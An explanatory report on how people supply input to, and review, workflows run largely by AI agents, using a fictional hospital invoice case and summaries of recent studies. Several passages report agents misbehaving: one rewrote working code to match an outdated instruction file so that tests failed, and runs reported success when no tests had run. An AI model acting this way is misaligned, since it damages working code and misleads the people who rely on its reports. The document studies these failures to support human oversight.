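# Human input and review in workflows shared with AI agents

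## Where people act in a workflow run largely by agents

An AI agent is software that carries out several steps of a task, using tools such as search, spreadsheets or a payment system, without a person dictating each step. In some workplaces, agents now do most of the steps in a piece of work, and people act at two points. They supply the facts, decisions and reasons that the agents rely on, and they judge what the agents produce. Different people often do these two jobs, but they use the same files. A price that a buyer enters on Monday can determine hundreds of agent decisions by Friday, and the reviewer who approves those decisions usually relies on the same price.

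### Agents, workflows and shared records

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 developers, counts a system as an agent only if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, which excludes programs that merely complete lines of code. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines a workflow as a sequence of steps towards a goal, each with a smaller goal of its own. To pay a supplier, for example, a person or software has to match the invoice to an order, confirm the delivery, check the price, decide whether to pay, and make the payment.

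The shared record is the store of facts, decisions, reasons and results that people and agents both read and write. It can be as simple as the repository of slides, notes, specifications, data definitions and earlier work used by a scientific team that Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. A more formal example is the laboratory notebook that Penkov and Shen (2026) describe in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*. Seven people and several AI programs wrote to it, and between March and October 2026 the programs made 2,043 of the 7,710 writes, or 26%. Within a working session, the programs wrote every second or two, while the busiest human users wrote every 9 to 23 seconds, so a record like this can easily grow faster than anyone reads it.

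An entry is one item in the record. It has an author, a date and a status (proposed, current, replaced or withdrawn). The status can change while the text stays the same. Lindley and colleagues describe a goal that was current when an agent acted on it but that the team later replaced. An entry also needs provenance, the account of who or what produced it, when, and from which sources. Most entries have dependents, which are the later entries, outputs and actions that are based on them. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for a memory that several agents share, each entry therefore carries references to its sources and parent entries alongside its content. An entry's text can be on topic even after someone has withdrawn its source, and a reader may not be able to tell this from the text alone.

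### One invoice from start to finish

A fictional hospital purchasing office handles supplier invoices with the help of an agent. Its figures are also invented, but the kind of work is ordinary. According to The Decoder, 33.4% of sessions on Claude Cowork, an office-work agent from the AI company Anthropic, fall under business processes and operations, a category that includes reconciling spreadsheets.

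On Monday a buyer agrees a price of $4.10 a box with a supplier of surgical gloves. The buyer enters the price in the shared record, along with its start date and the reason for it, which is that the hospital has promised to order 20,000 boxes a year. This is an input point, a place in the workflow where a person adds facts, decisions or reasons that agents will rely on.

A review point is where a person judges an agent's output or planned action, before or after it takes effect. For example, suppose an agent receives an invoice for 500 boxes at $4.60 each. It finds the purchase order, confirms from the delivery note that 500 boxes came, looks up the agreed price and works out an overcharge of $250. It can propose to pay the invoice, query it with the supplier, or escalate it to a manager. It proposes a query, drafts the message, and records the proposal with references to the invoice, the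 order and the price entry. Before anything goes to the supplier, a reviewer compares the invoice with the price entry and approves the proposal.

Real work is less neat than this. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers overseeing their agents in four ways: setting instructions and limits before a run, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The first belongs to the input point and the last two to the review point. Joint planning is both at once, because the person adds decisions while judging the agent's plan. (Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so other workplaces may well have other habits.)

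### Four human acts and what each changes

People do four different things at these points, and much confusion comes from software that stores them all as "an edit".

| Act | Change in the record | In the glove case |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | A new entry appears; existing entries stay as they were | The buyer enters the $4.10 price |
| Approve or reject | The status of an existing output changes; its content does not | The reviewer approves the proposed query |
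| Correct | A right output or entry replaces a wrong one | The agent proposed "pay", and the reviewer changes it to "query" |
| Retract | An accepted entry loses its standing, and so does whatever rests on it | The buyer finds that the $4.10 price belonged to another supplier |

Adding something to a workflow does not make it approved. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), a proposal for a common record of mathematical research, states that a model's output should not gain reviewed status because it sits in a researcher's workspace, and that a conjecture remains a conjecture when a human enters it. An office may sensibly decide that a buyer's price counts as current as soon as the buyer enters it, but that decision is about the buyer's authority and does not mean anyone has checked the price.

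Approval is also different from the absence of an objection, so an invoice that no one has opened should never look like one that a reviewer has approved. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, treats approving, rejecting and abstaining as separate events. It is meant to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence or a missed deadline. Each event goes into an append-only log, where people and agents can add lines but nobody edits earlier ones.

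In the same draft, a correction keeps the original output, the exact change, the result, the reviewer's name and the reason. Shahid and colleagues add an optional mark for whether the person refined the agent's decision or substituted a different one. The mark is useful because a reviewer who softens the wording of a query to the glove supplier and one who changes "pay" to "query" have both edited a draft, but only the second has found the kind of error that costs the hospital money.

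In the laboratory notebook, Penkov and Shen found two pairs of hardness and stiffness values attached to one measurement, with nothing to show which pair was current. Only the second pair matched the instrument's own files. Whoever typed it had added the right values without marking the first pair as wrong.

Of the actions people take in the workflow, retraction affects the most work. Correcting a proposal replaces one wrong answer with a right one, but when the buyer withdraws the $4.10 price, there may be no right price to replace it yet. Every proposal that used the price is then in doubt, including those that reviewers approved weeks ago. Some payments also depended on the price, and changing their status in the record does not recover the money.

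### How people and agents divide the work

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session, classified them as planning or execution, and credited each to the person or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

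In the same data, a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. Each instruction led to around ten agent actions, and each round produced 2,400 words of output on average, so reading everything would mean reading roughly ten thousand words a session. The agent took about five actions per instruction from people the model rated as novices in the subject, and about twelve from those it rated as experts. Novices' sessions met the study's strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people at or above the middle of the expertise scale. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, which makes it less likely that experts merely chose easier tasks, but the result is still a correlation.

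These data come from one company and cover one kind of work. More than half the sessions were spent writing, fixing or testing code, and the analysis leaves out automated use in which no person takes part, which is a substantial share of the total. A Claude model did the labelling, so one of the company's models judged how much another had decided. The researchers also could not see what happened to the work afterwards. The rough split between planning and execution probably holds in other fields, but the percentages should not be assumed to. In the purchasing office, for example, hardly anyone plans an individual invoice, because people did the planning earlier when they entered the prices and rules that govern every invoice.

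There is less evidence from outside coding. For *KOLAB* (2026), Hayati, Setiani and colleagues recorded 50 professionals in 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, as they worked with AI agents on problems from their own jobs. Two annotators labelled 692 moments when a person responded to the AI's output. People used the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, changed it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. An output that someone adopted may still have been wrong. The annotators also had no label for retracting an earlier decision, and the sessions, which averaged 69 minutes, were probably too short for most changes of mind.

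When an agent takes over a whole task, the person's work shifts towards reviewing. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2025, with models much weaker than today's. People who used AI for a single step kept their usual way of working and were 24.3% faster, while people who handed over the entire task moved from building to reviewing and debugging, and were 17.7% slower. The slowdown should carry little weight because, judging by the study's proportions, it comes from about three of the 48 human workflows, and those people tended to know less about the task. The shift towards reviewing is easier to believe because it turns up elsewhere. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything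 their agents wrote. Anthropic is a very unusual employer, but any workplace that adopts agents heavily should expect them to produce more than its staff have time to read.

### An older worry about the person who checks

Psychologists worried about this arrangement long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over. Designers automated what they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little support, while the operators' attention and skill faded from disuse. A deeper problem was that if a plant installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The argument is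 strongest where the check must happen in real time, as in a chemical plant. An invoice can wait a few hours while a reviewer compares it with the contract. Even so, a reviewer who has seen a long run of sound proposals is likely to check the next one less carefully. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias.

### A week in the purchasing office

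The office receives 1,000 invoices a week, and the agent proposes whether to pay, query or escalate each one. Of these proposals, 40, or 4%, are wrong. The reviewers have 60 hours a week between them, which allows 3.6 minutes per proposal if they spend the same time on every one. At that pace, a reviewer comes to a wrong proposal about once every 25 proposals, or every 90 minutes.

A review's detection rate, *s*, is the share of wrong outputs it finds. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes review and goes into use. If reviewers check everything, the office has 40 × (1 − *s*) escaped errors a week. When *s* is 0.7, they catch 28 of the 40 wrong proposals and miss 12 each week, or 624 a year.

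The value of *s* depends partly on how diligent the reviewers are and partly on what they check the agent's work against. Suppose the buyer had typed $4.60 on Monday when the contract price was $4.10. The agent would have compared Thursday's invoice with the price entry, found that they matched, and proposed to pay. The reviewer would have made the same comparison and approved. This is a shared error, a mistake that two checkers, or a worker and a checker, both make for the same reason. Doubling the 3.6 minutes of review would have helped only if the reviewer had spent some of that time reading the contract.

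## Contributing facts, decisions and reasons that agents can use

In the glove case, the agent found the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note without help, but it needed the buyer to supply the $4.10 price and the reason for it. People giving input are most useful when they supply facts and reasons that the agent can't find itself. Describing what it could look up is mostly a waste of their time.

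### What an agent cannot find for itself

An agent can read every invoice the hospital has received and still not know the office's goal, such as whether it would rather recover every dollar or keep a financially fragile supplier in business. Unwritten rules are harder for people to supply because those who follow them have often stopped noticing them. Exceptions may be written down, but in a document the agent has no reason to open.

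*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from purchasing at an imagined company. The standard procedure allows price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but a separate policy sends price differences of any size on medical equipment to compliance staff. An agent that had read only the procedure would accept a €200 difference on an infusion pump.

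People leave out more than they realise. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening and final versions of questions that three junior researchers asked an AI search agent over two weeks. In the 176 cases where the final version contained something new, it added scope, such as a period or a population, in 45%, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are too few to generalise much from these percentages. But the study also removed the same kinds of detail from standard test questions. Losing the scope or the exact term clearly made the answers less useful, while losing a preference usually mattered less. Someone short of time should therefore start with scope and exact terms.

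One way to uncover unwritten rules is to decide when the agent should interrupt somebody. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) spent a month observing online communities of AI agents. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* describes a discussion there about when an agent should wake its owner. Many participants settled on escalating immediately if the matter involved money, safety or anything irreversible, and leaving the rest until morning. Owners said that writing such rules made them rethink their own priorities. This is informal evidence from researchers who run agents themselves, but the exercise takes an office very little effort.

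### Why a rule needs its reason

Suppose the purchasing manager writes, "Pay without a query if the overcharge is under $50." The manager's reason is that a query takes about an hour of staff time, which costs the hospital roughly $50.

A supplier then overcharges by $40 on each of 30 invoices in a month. An agent with only the instruction pays all 30, and the hospital loses $1,200. An agent that also has the reason can work out that a single $50 query might recover the whole amount, and can propose one. If the supplier later opens an online form that cuts a query to five minutes, the agent can point out that the $50 limit is now too high and ask the manager for a new one. If an invoice for an infusion pump is $30 too high because the supplier sent a different model, the agent should escalate it, because the cost of staff time doesn't justify ignoring the difference.

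An agent that knows the reason for a rule can also use it to argue for an exception the office never meant to allow, so the entry should say when a rule has no exceptions. Even then, wording may not be enough. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared written instructions with the code that agents produced in real projects. The agents followed most of the instructions that the researchers could check, but essentially never followed some of them. If nobody may change a supplier's bank details based only on an email, the payment system should also block the change.

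The case for writing down reasons rests more on argument than on measurement. Kirchdorfer and colleagues store a purpose with every rule, but they did not test the same rules without the purposes. An office could test this by giving an agent 20 unusual past invoices, first with only the rules and then with the reasons added, and comparing its proposals with what experienced staff decided.

### Choosing what to write

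The best evidence on what to include comes from programming, where many teams keep an instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 established programming tasks and on 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written such files. Files written by an AI model slightly lowered the success rate, which could easily be chance, and raised the cost of running the agents by 20 to 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%, but they did significantly better than the AI-written files.

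The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used a software tool 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never when it did not. They also searched more and ran more tests when they had a file. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing only what the project's existing documentation leaves out.

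In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that instruction files made no measurable difference to whether agents solved the task across 288 runs. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The near misses suggest why the files helped so little, since the agents had made design and coding mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. One sentence did seem to help. In a project whose file warned that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, one of the two agents ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from five tasks, but without the warning, an agent would learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

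Guidance worked much better in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested "skills", packages of written procedures that an agent can open when a task needs them. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills prepared by people with relevant expertise raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Packages with three or fewer parts worked better than longer ones. Agents that first wrote their own skills scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without any, partly because some of what they wrote was confidently wrong.

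These results are compatible because instruction files mostly described code that the agent could read directly, whereas the skills supplied specialist methods that models are less likely to have learned. The gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering. The average probably overstates the benefit, because the organisers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

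The same guidance can help one agent and hurt another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) that on 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and software and hurt others. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one fixed set of guidance raised one model's success by 2.8 points and lowered another's by 3.8. Revising the guidance after seeing where agents failed gave better results. An office should therefore start with a short text, test it on real cases, and test it again when changing models.

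### Writing before reading the agent's draft

Agents can draft an entry in seconds, but their drafts can cause anchoring, in which seeing a number or opinion pulls a person's judgement towards it.

In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing a suggested number and some background information. Their estimates were 51% of the way from the suggested number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw the background first. Suppose the hospital will need 20,000 boxes of gloves next year and an agent suggests 30,000 in its draft. If the same proportions held, a buyer who read the draft first would settle on about 24,900, and one who read the order history first would settle on about 23,200. If the buyer writes down an estimate before opening the draft, the draft can't influence that estimate.

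AI text has a similar effect on opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary swayed people's view of a product more when they read it before other customers' reviews than when they read it afterwards. The reviews themselves did not sway people more when read first. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion in view. The suggestion shifted their wording and opinions towards its own, mostly in a task where the AI gave a complete answer. A partial suggestion had less effect, so a person who wants help getting started is better off asking the agent for questions or headings.

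None of these experiments involved experts recording facts they already knew. A buyer who negotiated the $4.10 price last week is unlikely to forget it because a draft says $4.60. The precaution matters more for estimates, judgements and reasons, where the buyer has no firm memory to compare with the draft. Two rough sentences are enough. The agent can then tidy the wording, and the buyer can check that the meaning hasn't changed.

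### Marking certainty and scope

The buyer's entry might read, "Surgical gloves from this supplier cost $4.10 a box, delivery included, for the main hospital, on orders from 2 March. This is in the signed contract. We got the price by promising to order 20,000 boxes a year. I think it also covers the outpatient clinic, but I have not checked." Without the last sentence, an agent handling a clinic invoice would have to guess whether the price applies, and might treat its guess as policy.

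Kirchdorfer and colleagues wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. The five about purchasing contained 11 rules. An agent then accepted or refused ten purchase requests, four times each. With no access to the rules, it handled 30% of the runs correctly. When it could search the documents for relevant passages, it got 70% right with one model and 80% with another. When software had first split the documents into single rules, each with its scope, required action and purpose, it got 88% and 95% right with the same two models.

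The search had failed on rules that apply to everything. A request for notebooks has little in common with a finance policy that requires a cost centre for every purchase, so the search missed that policy. After splitting, most of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate requests, which the researchers traced to one rule that was too broad.

The test was small, and the stronger model's gap between 80% and 95% is only six runs out of 40. Software also extracted the rules from documents that already contained everything the agent needed, so the result does not show how well people write such rules or what happens to rules nobody has written down.

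### Checking what the agent understood

Agents seldom ask when an entry is unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, background information or restrictions vague or absent. Across 20,160 runs, agents on three of the four software systems asked a question in about one in ten of the incomplete tasks, while agents on the other system asked in about one in four.

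Huang and colleagues then estimated how much full answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent had asked a question, they substituted the same agent's success rate with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, largely because agents rarely asked about restrictions. People should therefore state restrictions without waiting for a question.

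Telling an agent to ask when in doubt works poorly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar tendency to ask safe, generic questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions take up the user's time without improving the work.

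A more practical check is to have the agent apply the new entry to a few cases, including one just outside its scope. After writing the $50 rule, the manager could ask what the agent would do with a single $40 overcharge, with 30 of them from one supplier, and with a $30 difference on an infusion pump. If the agent proposes to pay in all three cases, the manager can see what the rule is missing. The studies above did not test this method, but the manager can judge the answers in a minute. Asking the agent to restate the rule is less informative, because an agent can repeat a rule accurately and still misapply it.

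### When the agent writes the lesson

Busy people rarely stop to write entries, so some companies have the agent do it. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system that selected teams use at SAP, a business software company. While helping a programmer, a coding assistant keeps notes on what it learns. When a task ends, a script finds any changes to the notes and prompts the programmer for permission to share them. Other AI programs then rewrite the approved changes as questions and answers, check them for secrets and unsafe code, and compare them with what is already in the shared store.

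By 22 July 2026 the system had processed 900 contributed lessons. Of these, 483 produced a total of 1,144 stored memories, and 417 produced none. Developers who looked at some of the 417 judged that almost all repeated existing knowledge, which would mean the filter was working as intended. But the system did not record the stage at which it dropped each lesson, so this remains an impression.

The figures measure how much material passed through the system. Dhanyamraju and Raghav had not yet measured whether agents find the right memories or do better work with them. They also acknowledge that a memory that is wrong but looks ordinary can get through and mislead other agents until enough users vote it down. The programmer only has to approve text that the assistant wrote, so anchoring is likely. Asking the programmer to add one sentence on when the lesson would not apply would slow the process,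 but it would add something the assistant may not know.

Neither SAP project shows that people can write good entries under ordinary working conditions, or that good entries reduce mistakes in a real office.

### How input fails

| Failure | In the purchasing office | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody recorded that medical equipment goes to compliance | Reviewers keep making the same change, or the agent mentions an assumption |
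| Wrong | The buyer typed $4.60 instead of $4.10 | The agent's work matches the record but not an outside source, such as the contract |
| Ambiguous | A rule says to query "large" overcharges | Similar invoices get different proposals, or the agent searches for unusually long |
| Out of date | The agreed price ended in December | The agent reports a conflict with a newer document, or its steps fail and it tries another way |
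| AI text entered as a person's view | A buyer pastes in the agent's explanation of a price rise | The entry closely follows an agent's draft, and the buyer cannot explain it |

Missing input is hard to notice because the output may still look sound. In tests by Wen and colleagues, answers to incomplete questions cited their sources as accurately as before but were less likely to meet the user's need. Agents mostly failed to notice the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and those answers tended to suffer even more, perhaps because the gaps were larger. A reviewer who reads "I assumed" should treat it as a request to add an entry. A missing restriction may produce no warning at all, since agents in AM-Bench finished just as many tasks without the restriction.

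Ambiguity is more often visible in the agent's work. When Huang and colleagues made the background information ambiguous, agents processed 69% more text than they did with full instructions, and their success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.8%. A sudden rise in the amount of text an agent processes for a routine task is therefore a reason to reread the entries the task relies on.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents added a feature to each of 40 small software projects, built so that their outdated instruction files contradicted the current code. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. The other agent, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. In 17 of those 20, the project's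 original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as information it has looked up. Developers train models to rank instructions higher than retrieved information, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. An old description phrased as a command gets the same priority. Adding a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report the conflict, raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

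The purchasing office could write, "If a price entry and the signed contract disagree, use the contract and report the difference." This instruction would also have caught the $4.60 typing error, provided the agent could open the contract and had reason to do so. But the office must choose the right source to put first. If it has just adopted a new rule and its files still reflect the old one, telling agents to copy existing practice would keep the old rule in use.

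Out-of-date input can persist because agents work around it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real instructions that had become outdated and recorded 732 runs. One instruction told agents to run tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and nearly always fixed the bug in the end. But in 19 of the 40 runs by one model, the first check of the repair ran no tests, often while the computer reported success. No agent corrected the instruction in any run, so it would misdirect the next agent in the same way. Correcting the line removed the wasted work, but when it was deleted, some agents still guessed the old folder.

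AI text under a person's name is probably the hardest failure to recognise from the record. Fluent wording is weak evidence, since many people use AI to tidy their sentences. Stronger signs are that the entry adds nothing to what the agent already had, or that the person approved it within seconds. If a buyer's entry explains why a price rose, a colleague can ask the buyer for the reason without the entry on screen. If the buyer does not know, the entry is still the agent's guess, and other agents and reviewers have been treating it as the buyer's knowledge.

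## Designing the shared record

A colleague who doubts a buyer's explanation of a price rise can ask the buyer about it only if the entry shows who wrote it. To check an entry, people need to know its author, date and source, and whether it still applies. They also need the reason behind it to correct it well, and links between entries to withdraw it. All of this takes a minute or two to record when the entry is written and can be impossible to reconstruct six months later.

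### One complete entry

The buyer's glove price, entered in full, could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Glove price 7, version 1 |
| Statement | $4.10 a box, delivery included |
| Scope | Surgical gloves from this supplier, for the main hospital |
| Author | The glove buyer (a person), without an agent's draft |
| Entered | Monday 2 March, 10:40 |
| Applies to | Orders placed from 2 March |
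| Source | Signed contract, price list on page 3 |
| Status | Current, on the buyer's authority; nobody else has checked it |
| Reason | The hospital promised to order 20,000 boxes a year |
| Rests on | The signed contract; the entry for the 20,000-box promise |
| Replaces | Glove price 6, $4.60 a box, for orders up to 1 March |
| Not known | Whether the price covers the outpatient clinic |

The entry has two dates because people often record a fact after it takes effect. If the buyer had typed the price on Wednesday, an agent working on Tuesday would have used $4.60. With both dates, a reviewer can see that the agent used the best information it had.

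A person uses "Source" to check the figure, while software uses the links under "Rests on" to find what a change affects. The price, for example, depends on the promise as well as the contract, because the supplier may withdraw the discount if the hospital cuts its order to 5,000 boxes.

An agent's output needs the same fields. The proposal to query the glove invoice would list the agent and its version as the author and link to the invoice, the order, the delivery note and version 1 of glove price 7. Without the price's version number, someone who followed the link after a price change might find a different figure from the one the agent read.

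### Provenance standards and the missing reviewer

An office can base these fields on *PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for provenance from the web standards body W3C. It covers things (such as a price entry), activities (such as a negotiation) and the people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility for them. It can record that one entry revises another, or that software acted on someone's behalf. In the second case, whoever delegated the work keeps some responsibility for the result, so an agent's proposal should also name the person or office it acted for.

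The W3C standard distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. For example, an agent may open 20 documents for one invoice and rely on four. Software can log all 20 automatically, but the standard doesn't specify how to decide which of them shaped the result. If the agent's proposal links to all 20, withdrawing any of them casts doubt on the proposal, usually for no good reason. If it links only to those the agent reports relying on, the agent may leave one out. It is safer to keep both lists and label them differently.

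*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C vocabulary to cover AI agents' prompts, responses and decisions. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer and one bad choice can affect every later layer. The system can trace an error back to the data and prompts behind it, and forward to the outputs it affected. But the evaluation was preliminary and did not measure whether people found errors faster, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

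These formats are weakest at recording what people do. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models don't specify how to represent corrections, rejected alternatives or human validation. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), newer formats, including PROV-AGENT, describe model calls and agent actions but not the user's assessment. An office could therefore log everything its agent did with the glove price and still not know why a reviewer approved the payment. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues for recording each decision explicitly, along with the rule behind it, the action that followed and its consequences.

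### A draft standard for recording review

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), the draft standard from Brightbeam AI, is meant to fill this gap. Shahid and colleagues start from nine requirements:

| Requirement | What it would mean in the purchasing office |
|---|---|
| Shared workspace | Buyers, reviewers and agents use one store of tasks, rules and evidence |
| Typed task lifecycle | Every invoice has a visible stage, such as assigned, in review or completed |
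| Structured human review | Reviewers record decisions in a standard form instead of in emails |
| Structured override | An edit keeps the exact change and the reason for it |
| Explicit abstention and escalation | "I should not decide this" looks different from no answer |
| Operational modes | A new agent first runs without any effect, then with every result reviewed, and only then normally |
| Composability | The office keeps its existing logins, tools and policy checks |
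| Portable evidence | An auditor can replay the history without the original software |
| Incremental adoption | The office can start with a simple log and add features such as signatures later |

CHAP stores a human edit as a typed difference, in a common format called JSON Patch. Each change has an operation (such as add, remove or replace), a location and, where needed, a new value. If the agent had proposed paying the glove invoice, the reviewer's edit would read "replace, at *action*, with *query*", followed by the reason, "The invoice shows $4.60 and the contract says $4.10." Software could later list all the proposals reviewers changed from "pay" to "query" and sort them by supplier or agent version. If the office had saved only the final versions, someone would have to compare documents by hand.

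The format is less informative for prose. When a reviewer rewrites a message to a supplier, the difference may show only that one paragraph replaced another, so the written reason has to explain the change. Shahid and colleagues also warn against assuming that every edit is right, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

Separating abstention from silence matters because they call for different responses. Suppose 30 of the week's 1,000 proposals have no decision by Friday. Nobody has opened 20 of them. A reviewer read the other 10 but could not tell whether the glove price covers the clinic. The 20 unopened proposals need a reviewer's time, but the other 10 need the buyer to read the contract, after which one new entry would settle all 10. A system that labels all 30 "pending" hides this difference, and one that treats a missed deadline as consent would pay all 30.

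In CHAP, people and agents can both abstain, and an abstention carries a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. An agent can also ask a person a short question with a deadline and a default answer. If the default takes effect because nobody replied, the record should show that, or someone may later mistake it for a person's decision.

CHAP had no reported test in real work when it came out in June 2026. Shahid and colleagues list trials across workplaces as future work, and their twelve workplace scenarios are illustrations. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026), a notice of the release, mentions no deployment either. Two versions of the software, in different programming languages, pass the same set of technical tests, which is evidence that separate systems can exchange these records. But the protocol can't detect a person who approves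 something without reading it, so the log would contain a valid, perhaps even digitally signed, approval that was worthless as evidence of review.

### Overwriting an entry or keeping every version

Overwriting keeps the record short and leaves only one price for an agent to find. This helps because agents often follow outdated instructions they find. Overwriting also removes personal details that nobody should have entered.

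But old versions are often still needed. Suppose an invoice arrives on 5 March for 500 boxes that the hospital ordered on 26 February, at $4.60 each. The invoice is right, because the new price of $4.10 covers only orders from 2 March onward. If the buyer had overwritten the old price, the agent would find a false $250 overcharge and propose a query. Nobody could tell which past proposals had used which price, either, and the office needs to know that whenever it withdraws a price.

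The office can get most of both advantages by keeping every version and showing an agent only the one that applies to the current order. This works only if whoever adds a new version also marks the old one as replaced. The laboratory notebook kept both pairs of hardness and stiffness values, but its readers couldn't tell which pair was current.

In CHAP, rolling back a mistake adds a correcting event to the log and leaves the earlier events in place. The software must also save each status change together with its log entry, so that an invoice can't be marked "approved" without a record of who approved it.

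Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping everything. Shahid and colleagues suggest storing sensitive material elsewhere, with its own access and deletion rules, and putting only a reference and a hash in the log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. Shahid and colleagues have not yet worked out how a permanent log fits with the right to erasure in European data protection law. Until someone does, an office should keep patients' names out of free-text reasons.

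### Typed fields or free text

Typed fields suit anything that software has to compare. An agent can check an invoice against a price, a supplier and a start date far more reliably if each has its own field, and a form can reject an entry without a source. Reasons and doubts fit badly into such fields. For example, replacing "We got this price by promising 20,000 boxes a year" with the reason code "volume discount" would remove most of the useful information.

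*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a Microsoft design for learning from closed customer-support cases. An AI worker reads a long case in batches and builds a summary with separate fields for technical terms, a timeline, the root cause and the steps that resolved the problem. The last three fields hold ordinary prose. When a later batch contradicts an earlier reading, the worker edits the summary with JSON Patch, and the system saves each edit and a snapshot in a revision history. A second agent then checks the finished summary and can consult the history and the original messages. If it judges a case unusable, the form requires a written reason. Any office could apply the same rule to rejected proposals.

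In a test on 826 synthetic support cases, the system searched for past cases with the same cause as a new one. Given only the customer's first message, it found at least one 84.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary search of the original text. On 30 real groups of duplicate software bug reports, the figures were 83.3% and 66.7%. These results support using well-organised summaries, but they provide little evidence about the editing. The cases were short enough for a worker to read each in one pass, so no later pass had to revise an earlier one. The reviewer was also an AI, so the study doesn't show whether people would use a revision history.

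People seem to like using forms to instruct agents. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026), a study of shared writing, participants could describe their agents in a form, in free notes or in both. They mostly used the form and added notes to only four of the agents they created from scratch. The form also had a button for AI suggestions, which supplied 79 of the 150 skills and areas of expertise that people entered. A completed form may therefore contain little that its named author thought of. To show this, the record would need to name an author for each field as well as for the entry.

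### Settling conflicts when writing or when reading

When two entries disagree, a person or the software has to determine which one counts. Many memory systems for agents resolve conflicts as they store new material. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from each document and overwrites an old fact when a new one conflicts with it, and SAP's system compares each new lesson with its existing store before saving it. This leaves later readers with less to sort through. But software that keeps only the newest fact can replace an approved decision with somebody's later proposal, and it deletes old facts before anyone knows which ones they will need.

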